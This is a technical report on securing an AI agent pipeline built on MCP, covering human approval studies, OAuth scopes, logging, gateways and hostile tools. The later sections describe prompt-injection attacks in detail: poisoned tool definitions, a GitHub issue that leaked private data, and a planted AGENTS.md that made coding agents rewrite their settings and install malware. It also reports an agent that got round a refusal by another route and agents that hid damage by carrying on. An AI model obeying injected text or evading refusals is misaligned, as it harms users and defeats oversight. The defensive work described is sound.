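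Even an attentive reviewer can miss a dangerous action if the approval prompt leaves out relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

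The researchers had 80 volunteers each use one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
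| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The last kind of prompt included a finding, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoice rows, and linked it to the steps that proved it. It included no advice on whether to refuse.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of reorganising those facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new layout did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 in both versions.

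In the refund pipeline, 70 prompts a day would take about 19 minutes with short descriptions and 39 minutes with the consequence shown. The extra 20 minutes would be worthwhile if the shop's catch rate rose as much as in the study. But Hossain and colleagues made half of all requests unsafe, and people probably look harder when unsafe requests are that common. They also ensured that the statements participants read were correct. In a separate test, the program meant to produce these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

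Blocking safe actions by mistake matters more when dangerous ones are rare. If the study's rates held for 500 actions, 5 of them dangerous, reviewers who saw the consequences would stop about 4 dangerous actions and refuse about 70 safe ones. The shop would need a quick way to reconsider refusals, or many customers would wait for money they were owed.

Automated reviewers also make better decisions when they can see what a command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 coding tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A model that read the whole conversation before deciding blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions. When the researchers ran each command in a sandbox and showed the model what had changed, it blocked 1.0%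 of the safe versions, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

The method covers only shell commands, and Wu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The shop can't run real refunds in a sandbox, but it can borrow the idea of safe twins, because two refund calls can look identical even when only one matches the carrier's report.

### A test with harmless planted actions

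*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their review is meaningful. The shop could plant wrong actions among its ordinary approval prompts, along with a similar but safe version of each.

| Planted action | Safe twin | What the reviewer has to notice |
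|---|---|---|
| A refund for a lamp that the customer signed for | The same refund for a lamp that the carrier lost | The delivery status |
| A refund for a payment that the shop has already refunded | The same refund with no earlier one | The refund history |
| A reply with another customer's invoice attached | The same reply with the right invoice | The name on the invoice |
| A changed tool definition that newly asks for the customer's whole letter | A changed definition that corrects a spelling mistake | The new input field |

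The test could run as follows:

1. Two people label every case separately as safe or dangerous. If they disagree, they clarify the rule or drop the case.
2. The developers make sure that approval has no effect. For prompts that the host creates, they display a prompt with no tool call behind it. For the payment server's questions, they use a test server with invented customers and no connection to real money. They then approve every case themselves to confirm that nothing happens.
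3. The host mixes two dangerous cases and two safe twins into each day's 70 real prompts, at random positions. Dangerous cases then make up less than 3% of the total. Twins should appear on different days, or staff will notice the pairs.
4. The shop tells its staff that tests take place, but not when. It uses the results to improve the prompts and not to punish individuals, who might otherwise protect themselves by refusing everything.
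5. The host records each decision, the time it took, the reason for any refusal and the number of prompts the person had already seen in that session.
6. The developers give the same cases to any automated reviewer they plan to use, and count how many cases both reviewers miss instead of multiplying the two rates.

After 20 working days, staff will have seen 40 dangerous cases and 40 safe twins. If they refuse 30 of the dangerous cases and 4 of the twins, the catch rate is 75% (95% interval about 60% to 86%) and the false-block rate is 10% (95% interval about 4% to 23%). These estimates are precise enough to tell a working control from a useless one, but not to measure fatigue. To reliably detect a fall like the one from 17% to 5%, the shop would need about 100 dangerous cases early in sessions and another 100 late.

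The developers should also test what happens after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. In a test copy of the whole pipeline, the developers can refuse a refund, let the agent continue and then check the balances. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it had carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

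The reasons for refusal help the shop decide what to change. If staff refuse safe refunds because they can't see the carrier's report, the approval prompt should include it. If they keep approving refunds for lamps that customers have signed for, the host should check each refund against the delivery status and block mismatches automatically. If neither a better prompt nor a simple check prevents a mistake, the shop can limit what the agent's login allows.

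## Limiting and recording what each agent may do

When the payment server receives a call to refund 84 euros, it can check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may make refunds (authorization). Neither check shows whether anyone intended this refund. An agent with valid credentials that misreads order A-1042 as A-1024 passes both checks and refunds the wrong customer. Approval prompts and checks against the shop's own records can catch such mistakes. Narrow permissions limit the damage from mistakes that get through, and good logs help the shop find out what happened.

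### How a client gets access to a remote server

MCP's rules for remote servers build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. An authorization server handles the login and issues an access token, a piece of text that the client attaches to its calls. Each token carries scopes, named permissions such as `payments:read`.

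Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the process, which in the refund pipeline would run as follows:

1. The client calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and says where to find its login details and, ideally, which scopes the client needs.
2. The client looks up the payment company's authorization server and saves its identifier, known as the issuer.
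3. The client opens the authorization server's page in a staff member's browser. The request names the payment server as the only place where the client will use the token.
4. The staff member logs in, sees which application wants which scopes, and agrees.
5. The browser returns a one-time code to the client, normally together with the issuer's identifier. The client compares this with the saved one and stops if they differ.
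6. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches it to every request. Each time, the payment server checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and names the payment server as its audience.

In step 4 the staff member agrees to the application's access in general, not to any particular refund.

The audience check limits what a misused token can do. If an attacker takes over the order server and copies the tokens it receives, the payment server will reject them. This works only if the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). The same page forbids servers to pass on a client's token, so the payment server needs a separate token to call a card processor.

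The issuer check in step 5 protects clients that deal with many authorization servers. Without it, an attacker who runs one of those servers could get the client to hand over an authorization code from a legitimate one. But servers don't yet have to include their identifier, and if a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client skips the check. A future version will probably make the identifier compulsory, and Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* advises developers to treat it as compulsory now.

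Local servers take their credentials from the environment they run in instead of using this process, so a local server often has whatever long-lived key someone put there.

### Optional, but stricter since 2024

Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a server that accepts calls from anyone still conforms to the specification. Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the rules for servers that do support authorization have tightened in every version since the first.

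| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web address where they publish a description |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer if the response includes it; the older method, automatic registration, is deprecated |

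The July version also ties a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes is new to OAuth. A company with an established login system can therefore mostly extend what it already does.

Older servers may still follow the rules in force when they were built, or none. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April. That figure includes every service the scan could reach, so it doesn't show how many lack a login. A team can test a server it plans to use by sending one call without a token and another with a token for a different server. A server with proper authorization rejects both.

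### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on their behalf, without needing to steal a password or token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a way to exploit proxy servers that connect many clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Once a user has consented, the outside service may skip its consent page the next time. An attacker who registers a client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link can then obtain access that the user never granted. The proxy therefore has to ask for the user's consent for each client before it contacts the service.

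An agent can be a confused deputy even if every login works correctly. The refund agent can reach mail, orders and payments, so a prompt injection in a customer's letter could make it issue a refund that isn't owed. The payment server would receive a valid token with the right scope, and nothing in the request would show that it originated in the letter.

The danger grows with the number of credentials, because the agent can read from one server and write to another. With n servers there are n × (n − 1) such routes, or 12 for 4 servers and 90 for 10. In an example from the NSA, users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to their repositories, so a malicious tool could read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Both permissions are ordinary, but the combination leaked data.

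Linking permissions to the user helps in some systems. Microsoft engineers combined user login with permissions on each document, so that a search could return only documents the user was allowed to see. In the shop, though, all staff can see every order, so a staff login does very little to limit which orders an agent can look up. The host has to take the customer's identity from the open case and refuse to look up anyone else's orders.

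Many systems do the opposite and make every call through one broad service account. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) call this the most corrosive mistake in running MCP, because it makes the other controls unenforceable. With a shared account, a server also cannot tell which user started a call, as *Why MCP security is different* complains. A token from a staff member's own login does identify her.

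### Checking who owns a state handle

State handles such as `bsk_a1b2c3` pass through the conversation, so they also turn up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another. Kale warns that a handle an attacker reads or plants through a hostile message is "a valid credential". It is one only if the server fails to check who is using it. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing the data under both the user's identifier and the handle:

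```python
def add_item(token, basket_id, sku):
    user_id = verify(token).user_id   # from the token, not the arguments
    basket = baskets.get((user_id, basket_id))
    if basket is None:
        return tool_error("This account has no such basket")
    basket.add(sku)
```

If another customer sends the same `basket_id`, the lookup finds nothing. The server has to repeat the check on every call because it keeps no session and because the caller may have lost access since the last call. Session identifiers needed a similar check, but Alexander points out that the official Python kit accepted them without confirming that the caller had opened the session.

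The check only distinguishes between login accounts. If all the shop's agents use one account at the payment company, the check keeps out other shops but doesn't stop the marketing agent from using one of the refund agent's handles. It also can't prevent a confused deputy from using its own user's handles. On a server without a login, the handle is the only protection, so Alexander recommends giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

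### Permissions for the refund pipeline

The shop can reduce its exposure by dividing the work and giving each part only the scopes it needs. The scope names here are invented because each server defines its own.

| Part of the pipeline | Scopes | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads letters | `mail:read` | Look up orders, make refunds or send mail |
| Agent that handles the case | `orders:read`, `payments:read`, `refunds:create`, `claims:create` | Read letters, send mail or change orders |
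| Agent that drafts replies | None; the host supplies the facts | Reach any server |
| Host code that sends replies | `mail:send` | Send anything except standard or approved replies |

This split keeps text from strangers away from the agent that can issue refunds, but only if the host holds separate tokens for each agent and offers each one only its own tools. If all the agents share one set of tokens, nothing enforces the limits in the table.

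Scopes are also coarse. `refunds:create` can't limit an agent to refunds of up to 50 euros, once per order, and only if the carrier has lost the parcel. Security Best Practices, the protocol's own guide, lists relying on scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

An agent can start with permission to read and ask for more when it needs it. If the case agent has only `payments:read` and tries to make a refund, the payment server should answer:

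```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:create",
                         resource_metadata="https://pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client then sends the staff member back to the consent page and requests a token with both the old and new scopes, which is called step-up authorization. Because the client keeps the old scopes, permissions accumulate, and an agent that needed `refunds:create` once in the morning may still have it in the evening. The shop can have its host discard the tokens at the end of each shift and start again with read access. An agent that runs at night has nobody to approve new scopes, so the shop has to set its scopes beforehand and let it stop when they aren't enough.

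A server can undermine these limits by not naming a scope in its first refusal, because the client then requests every scope the server advertises. If the server advertises all its scopes, the client gets full access unless the user or the authorization server shortens the list.

A server may also return different tool lists to callers with different permissions, because every request carries its own token. The payment server could show `refund_card_payment` only to callers with `refunds:create`. As with any filtered list, `cacheScope` must be `private` and the server must still check each call. A search gateway such as PayPal's SCOUT would have to filter its results the same way. GitHub sets a stricter limit in its own agent workflows, where the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

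### What to record

The host should write a record for every call, including the ones it refuses. For a refund it might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:17Z",
  "case": "C-5581",
  "trace_id": "7c1e4a90b2d35f6688e0a1c49d27f3b5",
  "user": "staff-17",
  "agent": "case-agent 3.1",
  "server": "payments",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "tool": "refund_card_payment",
  "definition": "sha256:9b1f...",
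  "arguments": { "payment_id": "pay_7698", "amount_cents": 8400 },
  "decision": "allowed: refunds:create, approval required",
  "result": "input_required"
}
```

Most of these fields come from Nwodo and Garg's list of the minimum a record should contain. They want the whole chain of identities, from the user through the agent to the program that made the call, because a single "actor" field can't show on whose behalf an agent acted. They also want each decision recorded with the rule behind it and, for each handle, whether the caller was entitled to use it. The case number and the fingerprint of the tool's definition were added to suit the shop. The fingerprint shows which wording the model had read when it chose the tool.

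The NSA recommends logging the exact arguments of every call and, where feasible, a hash of the result, but Nwodo and Garg would mask sensitive arguments. For refunds, the log has to keep the payment identifier and amount readable, but it doesn't need a copy of the customer's letter if the case file already has one.

The `trace_id` links records from different programs. The host creates it when work on the case begins and sends it with each call in the `_meta` block:

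```json
"traceparent": "00-7c1e4a90b2d35f6688e0a1c49d27f3b5-5be1a0c27f9d4e63-01"
```

The parts are a version number, the trace identifier, an identifier for the step that made the call, and flags, as DZone explains. The payment server can pass the same trace identifier to the card processor with a new step identifier, so all three companies' records share one value. The Model Context Protocol has standardised the names of these fields but doesn't require anyone to send them. Without the fields, clients and servers produce separate traces, according to documentation from Langfuse, a monitoring company.

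The shop needs the log as well as traces, because monitoring systems usually keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time. It should therefore copy the trace identifier into permanent records. The case number is still necessary for work that takes days, such as a carrier's investigation, which may span several traces.

### Following a wrong refund

Suppose the customer with order A-1042 writes again to say no money has arrived. The shop does not yet check that an order belongs to the customer whose case is open. A supervisor searches the log for case C-5581, finds the trace identifier and lists every record that contains it.

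| Time | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Host | The letter reader outputs order number A-1024 |
| 10:02:11 | Order server | `get_order` for A-1024 returns one lamp, 84 euros, parcel lost |
| 10:02:14 | Payment server | `find_payment` returns `pay_7698` |
| 10:02:17 | Payment server | `refund_card_payment` returns `input_required` |
| 10:06:40 | Host | A staff member approves |
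| 10:06:41 | Payment server | 84 euros go to the card behind `pay_7698` |

The order number in the case file's letter is A-1042, so the mistake happened before the first tool call. Every later step, including the carrier's report, was correct but concerned the wrong order. The approval and the payment belong to a second call with a new `id`, and the trace identifier links it to the first. The payment server's log belongs to another company, but the shop can give that company the trace identifier and ask what it recorded.

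If more refunds may be going wrong, the supervisor should stop them before working out the cause:

1. Block `refund_card_payment` for this agent in the host or gateway, which takes effect at the next call.
2. Revoke the agent's access at the authorization server. A token already in use may keep working until it expires, if the payment server checks tokens without asking the authorization server.
3. Withdraw waiting approval prompts and queued retries, so that nobody approves a bad refund an hour later.
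4. Search the log for other refunds where the order in the call differs from the order in the customer's letter.

At 200 refunds in an eight-hour day, the agent makes about 25 an hour. A one-hour token could therefore allow about 25 more refunds after the shop revokes access, while a five-minute token could allow about two. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. Dhamsania also warns against servers that load their credentials once at start-up, because nobody can effectively revoke a token held in a running program's memory.

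### What the records miss

The log covers only calls that pass through the programs that write it, so it misses what agents do when they work through a shell instead, as some did in the tests by Alier Forment and colleagues. The shop can find such actions only by comparing its log with the other party's records. For instance, it can check each day's refunds on the payment company's statement against the log, and any refund missing from the log was made outside those programs.

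A server's log doesn't include calls that a gateway refuses, because those calls never reach the server. Nwodo and Garg recommend that gateways keep their own logs, since refused calls are often the most interesting ones for security.

Records also don't explain a model's calls. The shop can see that the letter reader turned A-1042 into A-1024, but not why. It can store the model's written reasoning, but a model can explain a misread number as plausibly as a correct one. Keeping the exact input and the model version is more useful, because developers can rerun the case several times and see how often the mistake recurs.

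The steps inside a server that runs its own model are missing from the shop's log too.

### The NSA's guidance as a checklist

In its May 2026 guidance, which predates the July version of the protocol, the NSA concludes that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The July version fully resolved few of the guidance's criticisms.

| Criticism in May | After July 2026 | What to check |
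|---|---|---|
| An attacker can take over a session | Answered by removing sessions, but state handles carry a similar risk | Does the server check each handle's owner? |
| Servers can send requests to clients | Mostly answered: servers may ask only while handling a client's call | Does the host show who is asking, and about which case? |
| Authentication is optional, and roles are missing | Remains; scopes cover part of what roles would do | Does the server reject calls without a token? |
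| Nothing governs how long tokens last or how to revoke them | Partly answered: rules on refreshing tokens, but no maximum lifetime | How long does access last after revocation? |
| A trusted server can change its tools without new approval | Remains | Does the host compare definitions with a saved copy? |
| Servers seldom keep tasks and data apart | Remains | Can one case read another case's data? |
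| Checks on inputs are left to developers | Remains | Does the server test ranges and sizes as well as types? |
| Repeated calls can repeat an action | Remains | Does a repeated refund pay only once? |
| Implementations behave differently | Partly answered by standard tests for new features | Has the team tested this host with this server? |
| Logs are poor or missing | Partly answered: standard trace fields, but no required records | Can a supervisor reconstruct one refund? |
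| Floods of requests can exhaust a server | Partly answered: gateways can limit calls by header | Is there a limit for each caller? |

The guidance also recommends measures that don't depend on the protocol. Companies should choose servers that somebody still maintains, since many popular ones have been abandoned, and keep a list of the versions they run. They should use the operating system's restrictions to confine tools and send outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only known addresses. They should also scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers. These ordinary security practices are probably the best place for most teams to start.

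The NSA also recommends signing individual messages, which is harder to adopt. The shop could sign its refund calls, but that achieves nothing until the payment company verifies the signatures. The `request_key` already guards against accidental repeats, so the shop can reasonably leave signing until later.

### A gateway as a control and as a weak point

A gateway becomes more useful as the number of servers grows. Nwodo and Garg describe a composite company with about 50 MCP endpoints, including seven for one product's testing, staging and production environments. The connection list doesn't show who owns each endpoint or which ones may handle real data. Without a gateway, the company would depend on 50 sets of developers to enforce each rule, and in an emergency it would have to switch off a tool in 50 separate places. IBM's gateway, ContextForge, can also trace calls across all the servers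 behind it.

In its guidance, the NSA recommends proxies for filtering traffic, but it calls security proxies designed for MCP limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. Dhamsania overstates the NSA's position by claiming that it and Microsoft independently reached the same answer, to put identity, permissions and logging in a layer in front of every server.

A gateway also adds a point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during that time no agent can reach any server. Running several copies reduces this risk, and the stateless protocol makes that easier. The gateway also needs to be fast, because an agent may need dozens of permission decisions for one task. Nwodo and Garg argue that if each decision takes more than a few milliseconds, teams will find ways around the gateway.

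The company has to decide beforehand what happens when the gateway fails. If agents may then call the servers directly, anyone who can crash the gateway can also switch off its rules. It is better to stop refunds until the gateway is back, because a customer can wait 43 minutes for an 84-euro refund. Lookups could use a separate route with a read-only token.

A break-in at the gateway would be worse than an outage. The protocol forbids a gateway from forwarding the tokens it receives, so it needs its own token for each server behind it and ends up holding credentials for the whole company. It can become the largest confused deputy in the system. Short-lived tokens, separate for each user and server, reduce what an intruder could do, but an intruder who controls the gateway can still misuse every token that passes through it.

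A gateway also lacks some of the facts needed to replace other checks. It can refuse `refund_card_payment` to the marketing agent, but it has no data on whether the carrier lost the parcel. Nwodo and Garg treat its decisions as a coarse filter and leave the final decision to the server, which holds the actual record.

Companies that mainly want central control over access can instead use an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets them manage access through their existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, as *MCP is now stateless* explains. The provider decides who gets a token but doesn't carry the calls, so a short outage mostly affects new logins. For the same reason, the provider can't inspect a refund or block an individual tool call.

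The shop has only three servers and one claims agent, so it can put its rules and logging in the host and does not need a gateway. It will need one once other teams build their own agents on the same servers, because the rules in the refund application's host apply only to that application.

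## Guarding against hostile tools and data

If the shop had given one agent all its tools, that agent could look up customers' home addresses, read letters from strangers and send email. Each tool does something ordinary by itself, but with all three, a letter containing a prompt injection could make the agent email customers' addresses to an attacker.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, this kind of leak can't happen.

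An agent can leak private data through an email, a public comment, or any call to a server that the attacker runs, because the attacker can read the call's arguments. A single hostile server can therefore both supply malicious instructions in its tool definitions and receive the private data that the agent gets from its other servers.

A confused deputy that pays out an unowed refund needs no private data at all, only a hostile letter and access to `refund_card_payment`.

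### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | How it works | Where a defence can act |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned definition | A tool's definition contains a prompt injection | Before the first connection, when somebody reads the definition, and in the host, which decides what the model sees |
| Definition changed after approval | A server first offers a harmless tool and later replaces its definition | The host or gateway, by comparing each definition with the approved one |
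| Imitated tool | A hostile server copies a trusted tool's name, so the agent calls the wrong tool | The host, by rejecting duplicate names or adding its own prefixes |
| Injection through results | An honest server returns text that an attacker wrote, such as an email | The host, by limiting what an agent can do once it has read such text |
| Flaw in server software | A bug lets an attacker misuse the server directly | The server's developers, by fixing the bug, and its operator, by updating and isolating the server |

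Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, coined the term "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the code editor Cursor were all susceptible. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because text in that tool's definition can change how the agent uses another server's tools. Tool search reduces this exposure because the model sees only the definitions that a search returns.

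Attackers can exploit flaws in server software without prompt injection, so even a model that resists every injection can't prevent these attacks. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp server that accepted requests on the user's machine without a login. Attackers could use it to send messages and steal files until version 0.2.1 fixed the problem.

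An extension called MCP Apps now also lets servers supply interactive web pages for the host to display. Kale warns that an attacker could store a malicious script in such a page, and the script would run when another user opened it. Hosts display these pages in a sandboxed frame, which limits the damage.

### The GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack that used only trusted tools. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, so the researchers opened one containing a prompt injection.

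The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and published information from them in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The leak included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

It was wrong to assume that results from a trusted server are safe to act on. GitHub's server worked as designed, and Invariant Labs points out that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. By default, Claude Desktop asked users to approve each tool call, but many had switched to "always allow".

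An earlier demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), did use a hostile server. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server they controlled, which offered a tool that returned a random fact. After the user had approved the tool, the next time the second server started, it replaced the tool's description with one containing a prompt injection. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

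Several assumptions failed here. The user had approved only the first description, and the host didn't announce the change. The agent never called the hostile tool, so a log of calls to that server would have been empty. Cursor displayed the outgoing message for approval, but the visible part looked like a short greeting, and the user would have had to scroll right to see the chat history. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong.

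In a second experiment, the researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing a prompt injection, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack used no hostile server, but it was somewhat harder because the researchers had to adapt the text to the format of the server's results. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to instructions in tool results than to those in tool definitions.

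Both reports describe tests that researchers ran on their own accounts, using models from 2025. The tests prove that the attack routes exist but do not measure how often an attack would work today.

### A planted file that changes an agent's settings

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a real attempted attack on a customer's machine. Coding agents read instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md`, in the folder where they start. The customer had started OpenAI's Codex in the Downloads folder, which contained a hostile `AGENTS.md`. The agent followed the file and tried to install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

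A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose its name and contents. The attacker's file may have arrived this way, but the company could not confirm it (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). When the researchers tested the file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

The planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, which let the attacker run code or steal the agent's login token. An agent's configuration usually lists its MCP servers and the commands that start them, so an agent that can edit these settings can add a server that nobody has vetted. Developers should therefore store the list of servers where the agent can't change it.

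Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. David recommends never starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control, advice that doesn't depend on those figures.

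### Exposed, vulnerable and attacked

Large numbers about MCP security often mix up servers that outsiders can reach, servers with a known weakness, and servers that somebody has attacked.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 exposed servers as of 28 April 2026, four days after Censys started scanning for them. By 6 May Censys had found more than 21,000, though part of that rise may come from the scan reaching more of the internet. A scanner that had not logged in could see at least one tool on 11,379 of the first 12,520 servers. About 90 offered a tool with a name such as `run_command`, and 1,056 offered direct access to databases.

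Censys read the tool lists but never called a tool. Some tools may require a password when called, and others may be demonstrations or traps for attackers. One server openly advertised malicious tools and was probably a teaching example. Thousands of operators let strangers read their tool lists, but the scan doesn't show how many would also let them run commands.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates how many installations are vulnerable to a weakness in how hosts launch local servers. A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, and the official kits run whatever command they find there. If an application lets outsiders write to that configuration, for example through a web form, those outsiders can run any program on the machine.

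The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate that includes more than 7,000 servers on the public internet. The confirmed cases are far fewer. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten flaws in specific products, three of them marked as patched.

According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, saying developers are responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. Anthropic has a point, since a host can't start a local program without running a command, but a safer default in the official kits would protect developers who overlook the danger. OX Security suggests a list of permitted commands. This would help only partly, because one of the ten flaws it reported lets an attacker get around such a list by hiding the harmful part in the arguments of a permitted command.

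There is less evidence of actual attacks. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host that ran no MCP server. Computers at 49 addresses had sent it correctly formed MCP opening messages, presumably to find servers whose tools they could list. This is clear evidence that somebody is searching for exposed servers on a large scale, but not that anyone has broken into one.

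Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes an attack in which researchers submitted fake error reports to a monitoring service, and coding agents later read them through MCP. The attack worked 85% of the time across more than 100 real targets, even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. The researchers found 2,388 organisations that were exposed because they accepted such reports from outsiders, but this count doesn't show that criminals had attacked any of them this way.

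### How often attacks succeed in benchmarks

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which ran 45 attacks on each combination of 18 models and 12 set-ups. Eleven of the set-ups were frameworks (libraries for building agents), and the other was a direct connection to a model.

In every run, the agent had access to a benign server with tools for files and web requests, and to a hostile server with poisoned tools. The researchers planted a secret in a folder and ran a web server to receive the secret if it leaked. The user's request was harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent opened the secret file, made a call containing the secret or the attacker's address, or contacted the attacker's web server.

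Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that gave a clear result, but the secret reached the web server in only 255 runs (2.8%). The smaller figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the hostile server's own tools, which the researchers had built to record the call without forwarding any data.

| Model | Successful attacks |
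|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The framework usually mattered much less than the model. In nine of the 12 set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked all 14 attacks that copied a trusted tool's name. In its remaining runs, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, about as often as elsewhere.

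Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checks tool definitions. They sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on MCP information unchanged. Microsoft said its framework's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of an MCP kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. Each answer is defensible for a general-purpose library, but together they leave the checks to whoever builds the application.

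Even a success rate of 1.5% is a problem if attackers can try often. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or 78%. Sending the same letter 100 times should work less well, because 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result when the researchers repeated the whole test. An attacker would therefore have to vary the wording.

The attacks all built on published techniques, which the newest models may have been trained on. A model's remarks also don't reliably show whether an attack has succeeded. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

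*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Each of the nine models faced 25 types of attack, with five versions of each type and three repetitions, for 3,375 trials in total. The attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 failed in 67.5% of its trials, compared with 12.4% in the other benchmark.

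The two benchmarks measure different things. COPEX includes attacks through the user's request, the client software and the network, and in many trials a second model judged whether the attack had succeeded. One attack redirected the client's network connection to a different server, and it worked against every model because no model could detect the redirection. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of attacks. The shop can use such tables to rule out weak models, but it should test its chosen model with its own hostile letters.

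More capable models are not always safer. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models followed poisoned definitions in over 89% of cases, while some weaker ones failed to carry out the complicated instructions. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, Anthropic's newest models were the most resistant, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Targeted training against prompt injection probably explains more of the difference between models than general ability does.

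### Whether the protocol itself adds risk

An agent that calls GitHub's API directly, or reads issues through a command-line tool, would receive the same planted text as the agent in the GitHub demonstration. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether MCP makes the problem worse by running the same tools and attacks with and without it. They used 847 scenarios and three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

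| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
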